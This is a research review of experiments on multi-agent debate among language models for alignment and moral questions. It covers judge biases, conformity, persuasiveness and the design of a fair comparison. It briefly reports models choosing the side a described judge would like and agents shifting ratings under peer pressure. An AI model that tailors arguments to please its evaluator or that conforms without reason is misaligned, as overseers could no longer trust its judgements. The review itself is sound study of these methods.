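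Some judges also discussed the debate with one another before their final verdict. People's scores barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Panels of seven copies of one model didn't improve either, but panels that mixed different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, and the researchers did not compare their discussion with a vote among the same models, so the gain may not require an exchange between different models.

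### What debaters already believe

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, tested whether a debater's own opinion affects its success. It used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions on which four models each gave a consistent answer, even when the question was reworded. The models argued both sides in debates against one another, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winners. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held.

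A model's advantage when it defends its own view may come from better arguments, or from its view coinciding with the side that is easier to defend or that the judge already prefers. When the debaters wrote at the same time, the judge favored the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Both results suggest that the advantage doesn't come entirely from better arguments.

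Assigning sides does not make a debate neutral. Two copies of one model hold the same view, so one of them always has to argue against it, even if they swap places. Two models that disagree avoid this problem because each can defend its own view. But when models could choose their sides and the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's view, the model often chose the side the judge would like. Researchers should therefore not tell debaters the judge's opinions. They should also have the debaters write at the same time, because when debaters took turns, the judge favored the second speaker in almost every pairing.

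### Different debaters or two copies

No published study seems to compare debates between different models with debates between two copies of one model, using the same judge and questions. Khan and colleagues ran debates between different models, but only to rate how persuasive each model was. They measured the judge's accuracy on debates between copies of one model, on a different set of questions. Jiang and colleagues used only pairs of different models, and Elasky and colleagues used the same model as proposer and critic.

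Two findings suggest that a different model might make a better critic. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critics reviewed solutions written by a copy of themselves, and most of their errors were approvals of wrong solutions. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned more wrong majorities than same-model teams did. But a different model helps only if it is also good at finding mistakes, and a weaker critic could easily cancel the benefit.

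### What carries over to alignment questions

Every accuracy figure in these experiments depends on an answer key. In their 2025 study of moral questions, Carro and colleagues could measure which side won but not whether that side was right. The condition that Elasky and colleagues identified, a critic that recognises correct answers better than the judge does, also can't be checked on a question with no agreed answer. They hypothesise that their results extend to such questions, and note that this is untested.

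Debate has helped most when the judge could check something specific, such as a quotation from a story or an input that makes a program fail. Some claims in alignment questions can also be checked, such as whether the auditor's copy in the fraud example would be safe, so it is reasonable to expect judged debate to expose factual mistakes and overlooked options in an answer about alignment.

Quotations and tests can't settle a disagreement over values, such as whether preventing fraud matters more than avoiding a false accusation. The verdict may then depend mostly on what the judge already thought and on which side the debaters find easier to argue. Even if the judge reaches the same verdict every time, that verdict could be wrong.

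## Experiments on alignment and moral questions

Without an answer key, researchers can't measure accuracy, so they measure how highly a rater scores the text, whether the models change their positions, or how closely the models' choices match those of surveyed people. These measures can conflict. For example, if all three agents on the fraud question switched from "no" to "yes", this would count as a change of position. The new answer might also match a survey better, if most people favour calling the police, even if the agents gave worse reasons for it.

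*Gradual Vigilance and Interval Communication* (2024) was an early report of success, finding that a modified form of debate beat both a single agent and ordinary debate on several public value-alignment datasets. It judges responses by their usefulness and harmlessness. Those criteria are sensible for handling a dangerous request, but they don't determine what an assistant should do when, as in the fraud case, acting and not acting could both cause harm.

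### A direct test with small models

Sarabamoun (2025), in *Ensemble Debates with Local Large Language Models for AI Alignment*, tested debate directly on alignment questions. The experiment consisted of 150 judged debates on 15 propositions, including one that universal basic income is necessary to address unemployment caused by AI. In each debate, a proponent and an opponent argued for two rounds.

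The debaters were small open models: four sizes of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two smaller models from the Mistral and Phi-3 families. Sarabamoun combined them into five rosters. Three differed mainly in the size of their models, one mixed models for variety, and one was weighted toward models known for reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 then scored the results on five qualities.

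| Quality | Single model | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality | 1.21 | 1.63 | +0.41 |
| Focus on alignment | 4.01 | 4.20 | +0.19 |
| Depth of reasoning | 4.13 | 4.93 | +0.80 |
| Attention to safety | 3.84 | 3.99 | +0.15 |
| Coherence | 2.32 | 2.40 | +0.08 |
| Overall | 3.13 | 3.48 | +0.35 |

Debate scored higher than the single model on every quality, and about half of the total gain came from depth of reasoning. The paper also reports a 34% improvement in argument quality, which is the largest percentage in the table only because the single model scored so close to the bottom of the scale.

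The gain varied widely among the ten categories of proposition. It was largest for truthfulness (+1.25), human enhancement (+0.80) and autonomy (+0.58), followed by fairness (+0.42), economics (+0.27), safety (+0.26), resource allocation (+0.23) and governance (+0.13). Debate scored lower on privacy (−0.15) and AI development (−0.27). Safety, governance and AI development are arguably the categories closest to alignment research, and their average gain was only 0.04 points. Sarabamoun suggests that debate may work less well on technical subjects. But with 15 propositions in ten categories, a single unusual proposition could decide a category's result.

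### What the test compared

The paper never defines its single-model baseline. One model may have played the proponent, the opponent and the judge, in which case the paper compared two kinds of debate and the result concerns only the choice of models. Or one model may have written an ordinary answer. The format alone could then explain the gain, because argument quality is scored on the arguments of both sides, and an ordinary answer may argue only one.

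The paper also doesn't say which model served as the baseline, how large it was, or how much computation it used. If it was a 7-billion-parameter model, some rosters had an advantage simply because they included models two to four times as large. Each response could be up to 512 tokens, so a debate with four arguments and a verdict could contain up to 2,560 tokens, five times the limit for a single answer. Sarabamoun compares costs only among the rosters. The roster with the smallest models provided 67% of the benefit of the roster with the largest, at 23% of the cost.

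The 512-token limit may have affected the scores. DeepSeek-R1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the limit could have cut off some responses before they reached an argument. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a similar limit ruined most of one model's debate answers. Here the limit could have favoured the debates if they included models that answer straight away and the baseline was DeepSeek-R1 alone. The paper doesn't report how many responses were incomplete.

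The scores rate the debate transcript rather than the final answer. The score for depth of reasoning depends partly on considering multiple perspectives, which a debate does by design because its two sides are told to disagree. Someone who asks whether basic income is necessary also needs a conclusion. The judge provides one by picking a winner, but the scores don't measure whether it picked well. The scoring model was also available as a debater, so it may have given higher scores to text that resembled its own. Sarabamoun checked some of the scores by hand but doesn't report how often they seemed right.

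Even the scale is uncertain, because the abstract describes a seven-point scale and the methods section describes scores from 1 to 10. The paper also gives a spread for each average, such as 3.13 ± 1.09 for the single model overall. The table's caption calls these spreads 95% confidence intervals, but the text calls them standard deviations. The text is probably right, because confidence intervals from this many debates should be much narrower.

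On that reading, one row of the table looks wrong. The single model's argument quality averages 1.21, with a standard deviation of 1.38. That is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7, and on a scale from 1 to 10 it requires nearly every text to score 1 and a few to score 10. More likely, the program recorded some scores as zero, perhaps when it couldn't find a number in the scoring model's response. If that happened more often in one arm than in the other, part of the difference reflects failed scoring.

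The result is therefore weak evidence that debate improves answers about alignment. Larger models, longer texts or a favourable format would explain it about as well as a real benefit would. Sarabamoun published the prompts and the debates, so other researchers could have people rate the debates.

### Groups that accept more harm

Other experiments measure how discussion changes models' positions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and five open models moral dilemmas from psychology. Some were personal dilemmas, in which someone causes harm directly, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five, and others were impersonal, in which the harm is less direct, such as flipping a switch with the same result. Each model rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 7, either alone or in a group of two or three copies.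 The groups talked for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgement.

In personal dilemmas, groups rated harm for the greater good as more acceptable than models working alone did (coefficient 0.594, standard error 0.051). Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8 (e^0.594). If a model working alone rated an action above the midpoint 30% of the time, group members would do so about 44% of the time. Agents in the same discussion influence one another, so their ratings are not independent and the true standard error is probably larger, but the effect would remain clear even if the error were tripled. All six models shifted in the same direction, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas.

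Whether this improves the groups' judgements depends on one's moral theory. Someone who thinks five lives outweigh one could call it progress, but it would be a decline to anyone who thinks it is wrong to kill a person as a means of saving others. Keshmirian and colleagues treat it as a risk, because a group of medical agents might give advice that conflicts with a doctor's duty not to harm patients. Groups of people show a similar shift, which makes the models' behaviour less surprising but doesn't justify it.

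The groups also seem to have become more tolerant of harm rather than more concerned for everyone's welfare. One questionnaire separates impartial concern for all people from willingness to harm someone as a means to an end. The paper's text reports that impartial concern rose when the models were taken together, but its results for individual models show a clear fall in three and no clear change in the other three. Willingness to harm rose in five of the six. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which no one would choose for the greater good.

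The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exchange, because group members also considered each dilemma repeatedly and were trying to agree, while a model on its own did neither. A single model that reconsidered its rating six times might also have changed it.

### The same instructions, alone and in a group

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, removed one of these differences by giving single models the same instructions as group members, including the statement that they belonged to a group. Six small or inexpensive models rated 90 moral statements from 1 to 7 alone, in groups of six copies of one model, and in a mixed group with one agent per model. In the groups, agents spoke in turn for four rounds. The first agent to speak had nothing to read yet and gave ratings much like those of a model on its own, so the later differences in ratings arose during the discussion.

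In the groups of copies, those differences were mostly small. Erisken and colleagues made twelve comparisons, with two versions of the questions for each model. They write that two thirds showed a statistically significant difference, but their table supports only six or seven. The effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.1 in ten of the twelve.

The mixed group differed more from the average of its members. On statements about harming some people to help others, the effect size was 0.42. The researchers also reversed the questions and the answer scale, so a consistent agent would get the same score both times. For example, one original statement is that it is right to cause extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions, and the reversed version is that it is right to let the millions suffer rather than cause the pain. The effect vanished with the reversed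 questions, so it is hard to call it a change in moral view.

Based on the reported statistics, the mixed group seems to have become less willing to accept harm on the original wording, while most of Keshmirian and colleagues' groups became more willing on a related set of questions. The two experiments used different models and instructions, so discussion may not move groups in any consistent direction.

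Some agents changed their ratings mainly because others had. An AI judge classified the reasons agents gave and attributed 63% of the relevant responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to peer pressure, compared with 0.2% from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The researchers had chosen instructions that made most groups converge, so these figures don't show how common conformity would be under other instructions.

One published transcript shows that agents can change their ratings with little argument. In this variant, a supervising model passed summaries between the agents, who rated the statement that people in a survival situation have a duty to share food equally with a stranger. In the first round, every agent that gave a readable rating chose 4 (neutral). In the second, Llama changed to 5 (slight agreement), and all the others also gave 5. Yet most of them still argued that looking after oneself could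 come first, which is a reason to reject equal sharing.

### Who gives way

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested debate between different models on 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It used the cases on which human commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs for up to four rounds. Each model could blame the poster, clear the poster, blame everyone, blame no one or ask for more information.

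When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 almost never gave way:

| Pair | Disagreed at first | GPT-4.1 changed its verdict | The other model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 33.9% | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 46.4% | 0.6% | 41.2% |

These figures are shares of all 1,000 cases. In the disputed cases alone, Claude changed its verdict 83% of the time and Gemini 89%. So when GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first and later agreed, they almost always settled on GPT-4.1's original verdict. A user could have got nearly the same result by asking GPT-4.1 alone.

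How firmly GPT-4.1 held to its own verdict depended on the debate format. When the models took turns and Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 read Claude's verdict before giving its own, and the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. Across all the turn-taking debates, each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by about nine. The effect on Claude was close to zero. Speaking order can therefore decide which model's moral view prevails.

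Sachdeva and van Nuenen also asked each model for verdicts outside a debate and found that the debate instructions alone could change the verdicts. Gemini cleared the person who posted in about 27% of cases on its own, but in 51–52% of its first verdicts in a debate, before it had read anything from the other model. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less. Comparing Gemini's solo verdicts with its final debate verdicts would have wrongly attributed this earlier shift to the exchange between the models.

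When debaters reached agreement, they also cited more of the same values, such as honesty or personal autonomy. This could result from either persuasion or conformity, because a model that adopts another's verdict to conform will probably adopt the reasons for it too.

### Disagreement without a change of answer

Qian found much less movement with newer models. The experiment tested teams of two or three agents on 50 multiple-choice opinion questions from international surveys. Some teams used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. Before each reply, an agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other's position, or no instruction about tone.

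Depending on the team, agents reported strong agreement with one another's arguments in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10–19% under hostile ones. But 92.2–96.6% of their chosen options were the same at the end of a debate as at the start, and mixed teams changed their choices no more than the others.

One reason may be that the agents had little to disagree about. Even without an instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with 65–92% of the messages they answered, so many probably began with the same answer. Qian therefore told some agents in the mixed teams to oppose whatever the other agent had just concluded. The share of recipients who strongly agreed with the argument they received fell from 50% to 6%, but only 7.7% of recipients changed their answer, compared with 6.4% when the debate ran normally.

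Agents did change their minds when they accepted an objection. When one agent leaned towards disagreeing and the second then strongly agreed with it, the second switched its answer in all 35 cases in teams that used only GPT-5.6 models, and in 11 of 20 cases in mixed teams. In one case, the first agent had pointed out how people normally read the survey question, which the second had overlooked. Qian suggests that such oversights are rare when every agent starts with the same information, and recommends giving agents different information or tools, though the experiment didn't test this.

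These results don't contradict the shifts that Keshmirian and colleagues found. In their study, a move from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale counted as a change, while in Qian's experiment an agent had to choose a different option. The pressure to agree also differed. Keshmirian and colleagues told agents to work towards a shared judgement, but Qian did so only in part, through the friendly instruction.

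Counting how often agents change position doesn't measure whether debate improves their answers. An agent may give up a sound view under pressure, or rightly keep one after hearing a bad objection. It may also improve its explanation without changing its position. In one of Qian's debates, two agents, Terra and Inkling, both completely disagreed with the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both criticisms and rewrote its explanation but kept its answer. A count of changed answers would not include this revision, though it may well have improved the explanation.

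### Agreement with surveyed people

Some researchers instead compare models' answers with people's. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five different models debate 1,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers estimated how strongly nine features, such as age or being human rather than an animal, affected the models' choices, then calculated the average gap between these preferences and people's.

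The gap between the models' choices and human preferences was 0.209 for their pooled first votes and 0.315 for their decisions after debate. Todorov and colleagues conclude that debate widened the gap by replacing graded judgements with simple rules such as always saving humans. The odds of changing a vote were about 27 times as high for agents that started in the minority as for agents in the majority, so moderate views tended to disappear.

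Part of the increase comes from the way the comparison treats votes. Suppose five models each spare the humans in 75% of dilemmas, independently of one another. Then 75% of all their votes spare the humans, but the majority does so in about 90% of dilemmas. Turning votes into a single decision therefore makes preferences more extreme even without debate. The main comparison is between pooled individual votes and group decisions, so it measures this effect and the effect of debate together. Comparing the group decisions with a majority vote taken before the debate would have separated the two effects.

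Comparing each model's votes before and after the debate avoids this problem and shows a much smaller change. The average gap between an individual model and people rose from 0.277 to 0.313. A Qwen model accounts for the whole increase. It started closest to people, at 0.111, and ended at 0.320, about the same as the others. The remaining four hardly changed on average. Debate made the models more alike, but the evidence that it made them less like people depends mainly on one model.

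A larger gap between the models' choices and people's isn't necessarily a moral failing. The gap grew most for the choice between humans and animals, because after debate the models saved the humans almost every time, more consistently than people had. Todorov and colleagues decline to say that the decisions after debate were morally worse. They also note that the models had debated, while the people in the Moral Machine data chose on their own. There are no matching data on what people would choose after discussing the same dilemmas.

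## Who rates the answers

When there is no answer key, whether debate beats a single model can depend on who rates the answers. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026), people preferred a single model's feedback, while an AI judge preferred feedback from a debate.

### Authors rank feedback on their own papers

Researchers who had written 44 meta-analyses in economics (papers that pool the results of earlier studies) each ranked three AI-written reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it. A leading model wrote one report in a single pass. Two multi-agent debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, wrote the others. Havranek and Irsova had built both tools and expected them to win. All the reports had the same length and template, and the researchers didn't know which system had written each one.

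The authors ranked the single pass higher than mad-research by 0.66 rank points on average (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and higher than paper-workshop by 0.57 (0.16 to 0.95). If 1 is the best rank and 3 the worst, the average ranks were about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. Random ranking would give each report an average of 2. Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass, so a lack of computation can't explain its lower rank. Condensing the debate might explain it, since a tool that produces a lot of material has to discard most of it to fit a fixed length.

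Three AI judges also assessed the reports. One of them, Gemini, came from a model family that had written none of the reports, and it would have ranked paper-workshop first. A researcher who had asked Gemini instead of the authors would have concluded that debate wins.

Gemini was not favouring text from its own model family, so using an unrelated judge isn't enough to make a comparison reliable. But the reversal doesn't prove that the authors were right. They know their papers better than any model does, but they may not welcome a report that exposes a serious flaw in a finished paper. Havranek and Irsova measured how useful the reports seemed, not whether following them improved the papers. The reversal also comes from only one judge and one field.

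The raters disagreed even more about human feedback. Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last, while the three AI judges almost always ranked it last. The authors' ranking may be too generous, because people are more likely to remember a report that helped them, but that doesn't explain why the AI judges ranked these reports so low.

### A debate that an AI judge preferred

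In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, only an AI judge rated the mixed-model debates, which beat voting by 6.4 and 5.3 points in two comparisons. The models invented a scientific idea from a single keyword in the first comparison and solved a practical problem with a few everyday objects in the second. The judge, a large Qwen model, scored the ideas for originality, feasibility and clarity, and the solutions for similar qualities.

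A smaller Qwen model was among the five debaters, but it took part in both the debate and the vote, so a judge's preference for Qwen's writing would not obviously favour either method. The instructions are a more serious concern, because the debate prompt told agents to filter out clichés and write a "highly original" response, which is close to what the judge's rubric rewards. The vote chose among first answers, which the agents seem to have written from the task alone. Part of the debate's gain may therefore come from telling the debaters what the rubric rewards.

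The researchers also had two other judges score a sample of the outputs, this time from copies of one small Qwen model. Debate beat voting by the following number of points out of 100:

| Task | Qwen judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Argumentative essays | 6.2 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Practical problems | 10.1 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| Creative writing | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

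All three judges rated debate higher on every task, so the result doesn't depend on any one judge. But the average gain was 6.3 points with the Qwen judge and only 2.2 with GPT-5.4, although both rated outputs from the same methods.

Three human annotators compared 120 pairs of texts, each with one text from a same-model debate and one from a single agent. Any two annotators agreed 79% of the time, and the Qwen judge agreed with their majority 81% of the time. The annotators did not compare debate with voting or read any mixed-model debates.

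The same-model experiments also included a single agent that revised its own work. Debate scored higher than this agent in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, which suggests that exchange between agents helps more than revision alone. With Gemma, debate beat voting by an average of 4.0 points but self-revision by only 2.0. Debate also used more computation, since five agents each wrote three versions.

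The two studies' results can both be true. One compared how inventive small models were, while the other started from a leading model and assessed how useful its criticism was to an expert. Combining ideas from several agents may well make a short proposal more original without making a report more useful to someone who already knows the paper's weaknesses.

The difference in raters could still explain part of the contrast. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) is closer in subject to Havranek and Irsova's experiment, but it used an AI judge. AI reviewers commented on papers, an automated system revised them, and Claude Fable 5 compared the results. In at least 92.5% of comparisons of overall quality, Claude rated papers revised with the full method, in which the reviewers deliberate, above those revised with reduced versions. The human authors in Havranek and Irsova's experiment had preferred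 a single pass, but they were comparing the feedback itself, whereas Claude was comparing revised papers.

### How AI judges are biased

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Google's guidance on the faults of AI judges. These judges may favour longer answers, give too much weight to grammar or formatting, react to the order of the options, and score related models more highly. They can also miss incorrect or unsafe content. Any of these faults could favour debate or the single model, depending on how their answers differ.

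A debate's answer tends to be longer than a single model's because it collects points from several agents. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* measured how length affected five AI judges, with positive scores meaning they preferred longer answers. Llama and two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers at −0.12. On the fraud question, a Gemini judge might therefore reward a debate for listing eight considerations, while a Claude judge might reward a single model for listing three.

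An answer can also look thorough because of its layout. Soumik found that style influenced judges much more than answer order did. The style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the judge, and mostly favoured text with headings and lists over plain prose. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports similar results from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. GPT-4o, an older model, reversed 39.4% of its choices after the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and 36.6% after they changed the length.

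Suppose debate and a single model are equally good, so a fair judge would choose each half the time. If debate's list-like layout alone reversed 39.4% of the verdicts against it, debate would win 69.7% of comparisons. The real effect is probably smaller, since the researchers rewrote their texts deliberately. Putting both answers in the same template removes most of this advantage, but agents may still write in a way that looks balanced, with an objection after every claim. Sarabamoun's scores were for the transcript, so the look of debate raised them directly.

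Soumik found that the order in which judges saw two answers had an effect of at most 0.04. This effect is easy to cancel. In the creative study's pairwise comparisons, the judge read each pair in both orders, and a method won only if both verdicts agreed. Carro and colleagues found that order matters more when the judge reads a debate in which the speakers took turns.

A judge model may favour answers written by its own model family. This gives mixed-model debates an advantage, because a group of models from several companies is more likely to include one from the judge's family. Using a newer judge may not help. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could make it worse. But in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models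 with different trained characters judged stories and favoured their own family only slightly.

**Shared errors.** The debaters and the judge may also have the same blind spots. If they all overlook a legal risk in the fraud case, it won't come up in the debate and the judge won't notice the omission. Peer review can be used to measure this because many papers already have reviews by people. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Even together, the models did not mention 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. Their combined ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as the combined ratings of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

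When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to people's. Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide whether to accept each paper based on its reviews. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human ones. A unanimous panel of AI judges can therefore be wrong, especially about text that other models wrote. Conference decisions can also be wrong, and this comparison gives the AI reviewers no credit for valid problems that people missed.

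Researchers can correct some of these biases. Soumik tested nine corrections, and the best raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference judgements by 11.5 points. Even so, the best judge in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash with several corrections, agreed with them only 71.0% of the time. Its kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, was 0.549:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

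By these figures, chance alone would produce agreement about 36% of the time. The judge's agreement rate was a little over halfway between that and 100%.

### How far raters agree

Raters agree much more when they can look up the answer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and asked panels of three AI judges to assess reviews of them. When the judges decided whether a review mentioned a planted error, their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When they decided whether some other criticism of the original paper was justified, with no list to check, their verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58. Rating answers to alignment questions resembles the second task.

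When people disagree with one another, researchers often ask whether an AI judge agrees with them as well as another person would. *Style over Substance?* (2026) made this comparison on 504 conference papers. It measured alignment as one minus the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score of the human reviewers, with all scores between 0 and 1. Alignment was 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.811 for GPT-5.5, 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.835 for an individual human reviewer, so Claude appeared to match the average human score more closely than a person did.

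A judge that avoids extreme scores can do well on this measure even if it can't tell good papers from bad ones. Suppose three papers have average human scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A judge that gave every paper 0.5 would have an alignment of 0.93. Claude, however, would score an accepted paper higher than a rejected one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

High agreement can also hide a bias that reverses a comparison between methods. Suppose a fair rater would give single answers an average of 0.60 and debate answers 0.57, and an AI judge gives the same scores but adds 0.05 to every debate answer. With equal numbers of single and debate answers, the judge's alignment with the fair rater is 0.975, yet it scores debate answers 0.02 higher than single ones on average. *Style over Substance?* warns that agreement with people doesn't rule out systematic bias. Researchers need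 to check whether a judge makes different mistakes about the two methods, as well as how often it is right.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Raters may agree more if they assess individual arguments rather than final answers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) takes this approach and is probably the best available benchmark of human judgment on alignment questions. It defines conceptual questions as those with no accessible correct answer or accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by considering arguments. Its topics include AI safety, ethics, decision theory and politics.

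They argue that raters can often agree about an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. For example, it is hard to say whether utilitarianism, the view that actions should produce the most total welfare, is the right moral theory. But if someone defends it only for cases with finite amounts of welfare, both supporters and opponents can see that an objection about infinite welfare is nearly irrelevant, because the context makes clear what the argument has to achieve. On the fraud question, two people who disagree about calling the police could similarly agree that "the assistant may have misread the files" is a good objection to an answer that ignored this possibility. The same objection would add little to an answer that already required a check.

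The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, about half of them written by models. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities:

- centrality: how important the criticised point is to the text
- strength: how successfully the critique attacks that point
- correctness: how far its claims are true
- clarity: how unambiguous it is after careful reading
- dead weight: how much of it has nothing to do with criticising the text

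They also rated whether the critique kept to a single issue and gave it an overall score. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes on average. The dead-weight score is especially useful for judging debates because it measures padding, which a judge biased toward length might reward.

One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the second premise hides the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave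 this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Four experts rated a subtler critique, which argued that approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces them to think strategically:

| Expert | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
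| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The strength scores differ by up to 0.39, but the overall scores differ by only 0.08. One expert may see a strong attack on a side issue where another sees a weaker attack on a more important one. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise using the product of centrality and strength, which varies less than strength alone. The experts agree closely on overall quality in these examples, but a few critiques can't establish how well experts agree in general, and the researchers acknowledge that some subjectivity remains. When experts disagreed strongly, they discussed the critique and could add a revised rating, and the dataset kept the original as well.

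Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so a model that agrees well with the dataset agrees mainly with Cooper. At most 507 critiques have ratings from more than one expert.

Cooper and colleagues tested several models as raters by comparing how they and Cooper ranked critiques of the same text. If Cooper's overall scores for two critiques are hᵢ and hⱼ, a model's loss for that pair is

|hᵢ − hⱼ| if the model ranks them in the opposite order, and 0 otherwise

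The researchers average this loss over all pairs for a text and then over all texts. Preferring the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument to the good one would give a loss of 1, but preferring a critique rated 0.30 to one rated 0.35 would give a loss of only 0.05.

More capable models generally did better, but letting a model reason at length before rating didn't usually help. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness, while no expert gave it more than 0.1 and 0.2. Cooper and colleagues describe this error, one of its largest, as typical of models that reach a wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving models worked examples prevented some of these failures. Newer models would probably do better, but a model could score well just by recognising writing style, because the model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak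 and the experts' long critiques are almost always strong.

Researchers have applied the same approach to scientific reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, rating each criticism for correctness, significance and evidence. In *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts rated 226 points from reviews of seven papers for soundness, severity and connection to the paper's claims. The experts' agreement was 0.597 with one another and 0.624 with a model. So a model can rate single criticisms about as well as another expert, at least on machine-learning papers, although the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

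Comparing whole answers still requires combining the ratings of their individual arguments. Suppose a single model's answer to the fraud question makes two arguments, each rated 0.8, and a debate's answer makes five, rated 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The debate wins on total score, 2.6 to 1.6, but loses on average score, 0.52 to 0.80. A reader who wants every relevant consideration might choose the total, while one who has to act on the answer might prefer the average.

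## How to design a fair comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a debate among three models, A, B and C, answers alignment questions better than A does alone. A is the best of the three. The researcher collects questions like the one about fraud, runs every method on each question, and has raters score the answers from 0 to 100.

### Four arms and two reference points

The experiment has four core arms. Each arm generates six answers to every question, and the same synthesiser merges each set of six into one final text.

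| | No exchange | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Six independent answers from A | Three copies of A answer, read one another's answers and revise |
| Mixed roster | Two independent answers each from A, B and C | A, B and C answer, read one another's answers and revise |

In every arm the synthesiser reads all six texts in random order, so the arms differ only in which models wrote the texts and whether those models had read the first three before writing the last three. The researcher can reuse the same first three answers in the arms with and without exchange, which saves money and removes some chance variation. For free text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this kind of baseline, in which one model reads several independent answers and writes the final one.

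A supporter of debate could reasonably object that the first drafts dilute the revised ones, so it's worth also running a version in which the synthesiser reads only the three revised answers. The researcher should decide beforehand which version is the main test.

Model A should also be the synthesiser. If a stronger model wrote the final text, some of the gain over A would come from that model's writing. But A may prefer its own phrasing when it merges answers, so the researcher should repeat part of the experiment with a different synthesiser.

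Two more arms serve as reference points. In the first, A gives a plain answer, then rewrites it to match the length and format of the merged texts. In the second, A makes the strongest case for each side, looks for objections to both, and then decides, all in one long pass. A can use as many tokens for this pass as the six answers use together. Bertalanič and Fortuna used a similar arm, with ten times the usual token budget and instructions to eliminate wrong answers, consider edge cases and verify the result.

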